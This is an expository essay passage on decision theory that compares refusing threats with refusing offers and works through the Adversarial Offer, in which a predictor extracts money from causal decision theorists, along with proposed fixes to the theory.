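Refusal is more useful against threats because it can stop people from making them. The central example in Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* is a threat that its maker would rather not carry out, because doing so would hurt both sides. The threatener gains only if the victim gives in, so he may not make the threat if he can see beforehand that the victim is too stubborn to yield.

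An offer differs from a threat because both sides gain if the offerer is honest. If Pascal is known for refusing offers, an honest Operator will make his offer to someone else, and Pascal will lose whatever he would have received. An honest offerer also has to keep a promise that works, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out. Schelling therefore argues that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. A huge promise should arouse more suspicion than an equally huge threat if the offerer would have to give something up to keep it.

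Timing also matters. According to Schelling, a potential victim should show obstinacy before the threatener commits himself, because refusing to give in after that doesn't deter the threat and may bring on the punishment. A victim can also avoid threats by being hard to reach. A racketeer, for example, can't sell protection to someone he never finds at home.

To see how much deterrence a policy of refusal needs, suppose that over a lifetime a known payer would receive N threats and a known refuser n. Each threatener demands a wallet worth w and threatens enough harm to make the expected loss from defying him c × w. For simplicity, assume that threateners leave people alone once they have paid. Always paying then costs N × w, and always refusing costs n × c × w, so refusing is better if

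n × c × w < N × w, which simplifies to n/N < 1/c

If c is 100, refusing is better than paying only if it deters more than 99% of threats. Someone who receives 1,000 threats and pays each time loses 1,000 units. Someone who refuses loses an expected 500 units if that reduces the threats to five, but an expected 2,000 if it reduces them only to 20.

A mugger who wants money gains nothing by threatening someone who always refuses, however much harm he threatens. The remaining danger comes from muggers who haven't heard about the policy of never paying or would enjoy carrying out the threat. The expected harm from some of their threats may be far more than 100 times the value of the wallet, and if utility has no lower limit, a single such threat can outweigh everything the policy saves.

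Paying has a similar risk, because a mugger who has received his five dollars might kill the 3↑↑↑↑3 people anyway. With so many lives at stake, the five dollars hardly matter. Suppose someone who pays would receive N threats, someone who refuses would receive n, and a fraction b of genuine threateners break their word after payment. If the threats a refuser still receives are no more likely to be genuine, refusing is better when n is less than b × N. For example, if a payer would receive 1,000 threats and one in 50 genuine threateners would kill even after being paid, refusing is better only if it reduces the number of threats to below 20.

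That assumption favours refusal. People who threaten a known refuser are presumably not after money, so they may be more likely than other threateners to mean what they say. Even so, an agent with unbounded utility can have a good reason, by his own standards, to refuse threats as a policy, but he has no such reason to refuse offers.

### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent who refuses threats but considers offers has to tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion says the usual method is to compare the proposal with a baseline of how things would go without it. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it doesn't. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but it would be an offer from a drug company to a patient who is already dying.

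People can disagree about the baseline. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip today's beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave has learned to expect, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat each other. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer likewise compares the outcome of refusal with how well off the recipient ought to be.

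For someone choosing a policy, it is more useful to ask whether they would still face the harm if everyone knew they would never pay. If the owner would beat the slave anyway, refusing the bargain does not deter the beating, however wrong it is. Conversely, suppose a mugger spreads a disease so that he can sell Pascal the cure. Pascal is already ill when he hears about the cure, so it looks like an offer. But the mugger spread the disease because he expected Pascal to pay, and he might not have done so if Pascal were known to refuse such deals.

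The forum post *[Stub] Extortion and Pascal's wager* applies the distinction to religion. It recommends responding to a god who offers heaven and ignoring one who threatens hell, assuming the god's decisions take account of how people would respond. One commenter replied that hell may be a fact about the universe rather than something a god uses to make people obey, in which case ignoring it wouldn't prevent it. Another commenter thought that eternal bliss and eternal torment would each outweigh every other moral consideration, so people should treat the two cases alike. That seems right if nothing can influence the god, since the only advantage of ignoring threats is that it may prevent them.

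### The Adversarial Offer

A manipulator who can predict the victim's choices doesn't need enormous stakes. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who makes money from boxes that cost $1 and contain at most $3.

Her victims follow causal decision theory, so they judge an option by what choosing it would cause. Followers of the main rival, evidential decision theory, judge an option by how well things are likely to go given that they choose it. The two theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the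 contents are already settled and the open box adds $1,000 either way. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because people who do so usually find $1,000,000 in it.

In the Adversarial Offer, the seller has two closed boxes. You may buy one for $1, or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted you would not buy, and you both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

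| Seller's prediction | You buy box 1 | You buy box 2 | You buy neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| You buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | $0 |
| You buy box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | $0 |
| You buy neither | +$2 | +$2 | $0 |

Whichever box you buy has a one-in-four chance of containing the money, so on average you lose $1 − (0.25 × $3) = $0.25. An evidential decision theorist therefore buys neither.

A causal decision theorist values each box by how likely it is to contain money before they take their own choice into account. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so the buyer pays a dollar for it, even though after paying they will think, as the seller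 does, that it is probably empty.

Most defences against long shots are useless here, because three dollars is far below any sensible ceiling on utility and a 25% chance is far too large to ignore. The buyer also doesn't have to believe any extravagant promise.

Caution about risk helps a little. An agent who squares every probability, as in the earlier example of Buchak's theory, values an even chance of $3 at 75 cents, so may keep the dollar. To tempt this agent reliably, the seller has to put more than $4 in each box she fills, and she then profits only if her predictions are right more than 75% of the time.

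Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. If a causal decision theorist knows they will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, they will pay the 20 cents. They could have kept their money by refusing both offers.

A third party can make the prediction and fill the boxes, so the seller knows no more about their contents than the buyer does. This avoids an objection that applied to repeated mugging, that the mugger knows more than Pascal.

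### Can the seller predict well enough?

A defender of causal decision theory may doubt that anyone could set this up. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that Newcomb's problem could happen in real life, because a predictor could use ordinary statistical patterns to predict well enough for the two theories to disagree, but that Newcomb insurance, a variant with two decisions in sequence, could not. The defender might suspect that the Adversarial Offer is similarly hard to arrange, because a buyer who works out which box people like them usually choose has a reason to take the other one.

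But the seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If her predictions are right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in each box she fills. A buyer who thinks a box has an even chance of containing the money values it at $1.05, while the seller expects to pay out 0.45 × 2.10, or about 95 cents. People find it hard to be completely unpredictable even when they try. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict its choice perfectly.

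Neal thinks that nearly perfect predictions about people would require simulating their thoughts. The person choosing then couldn't tell whether they were the original or the simulation, and the simulation's choice does affect what goes into the boxes. Neal concludes that a causal decision theorist should in that case take only one box in Newcomb's problem. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer also couldn't treat the contents as settled if the seller used such a simulation, but a seller with a 55% success rate wouldn't need one.

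The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict how it lands, the chosen box has an even chance of containing $3, and the buyer gains 50 cents on average. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a causal decision theorist never strictly prefers tossing the coin to buying the box that seems better. If one box always contained an extra cent, the buyer might have no reason to toss the coin. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so a causal decision theorist would go back to choosing without it.

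### Changing the theory

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the claim that causal decision theorists should buy a box. On the version of causal decision theory Schwarz prefers, an option must have the highest expected utility once you take into account that you are about to choose it. None of the three options passes this test. If you are about to buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If you are about to buy neither, both probably contain money, so buying one looks better.

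Schwarz concludes that you should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how your indecision will end, you make a profit on average, don't need to pay the 20 cents, and do better than an evidential decision theorist. If she can foresee it, neither indecision nor any choice is stable. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, but would also understand someone who held that rationality neither permits nor forbids any option. Schwarz's answer makes causal decision theory look less foolish, but it doesn't yet give a predictable buyer a rule that leads them to refuse.

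A resolute buyer could instead choose one policy for both days and stick to it. Refusing both offers is better than paying the 20 cents, so the buyer avoids the certain loss. But Oesterheld and Conitzer note that this makes no difference in the original offer, which involves only one decision. The seller has already made her prediction, and buying a box still looks better than buying nothing.

It is also unclear when the buyer should choose the policy. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans their brain on Friday, and they face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If they follow the policy they would have chosen at their first decision, on Thursday, they take one box, because a policy chosen before the scan can affect the prediction. Without the peppermint, their first decision comes on Saturday, after the scan, so they take both boxes. It would be strange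 for their choice of boxes to depend on whether they were offered a peppermint. It is also unclear whether the buyer's policy should cover his wife's choice if she makes Monday's decision using their shared bank account.

A different change does stop the buyer from losing money in the single offer. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities for what the boxes contain, and judge each option by the least favourable set they find reasonable. Box 1 is probably empty under one of these sets, and box 2 is probably empty under another. Buying either box then looks like a probable loss, so the buyer keeps the dollar. In Newcomb's problem, this buyer still takes both boxes, because doing so yields $1,000 more whatever the probabilities are.

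One could also accept the loss, since causal decision theorists already change their minds in Newcomb's problem. They would pay beforehand to commit to taking one box, but take both once the predictor has acted. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that this change is explained by the predictor filling the boxes, after which the agent can no longer influence her. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer pays on Monday only because they expect to treat Tuesday's choice differently on Tuesday.

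Evidential decision theorists avoid this seller, but they too will sometimes pay to restrict their later choices. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidential decision theorist who has not yet looked inside would pay to commit to taking only one, because being committed is evidence that it contains a million dollars. Once they see the contents, they would rather take both.
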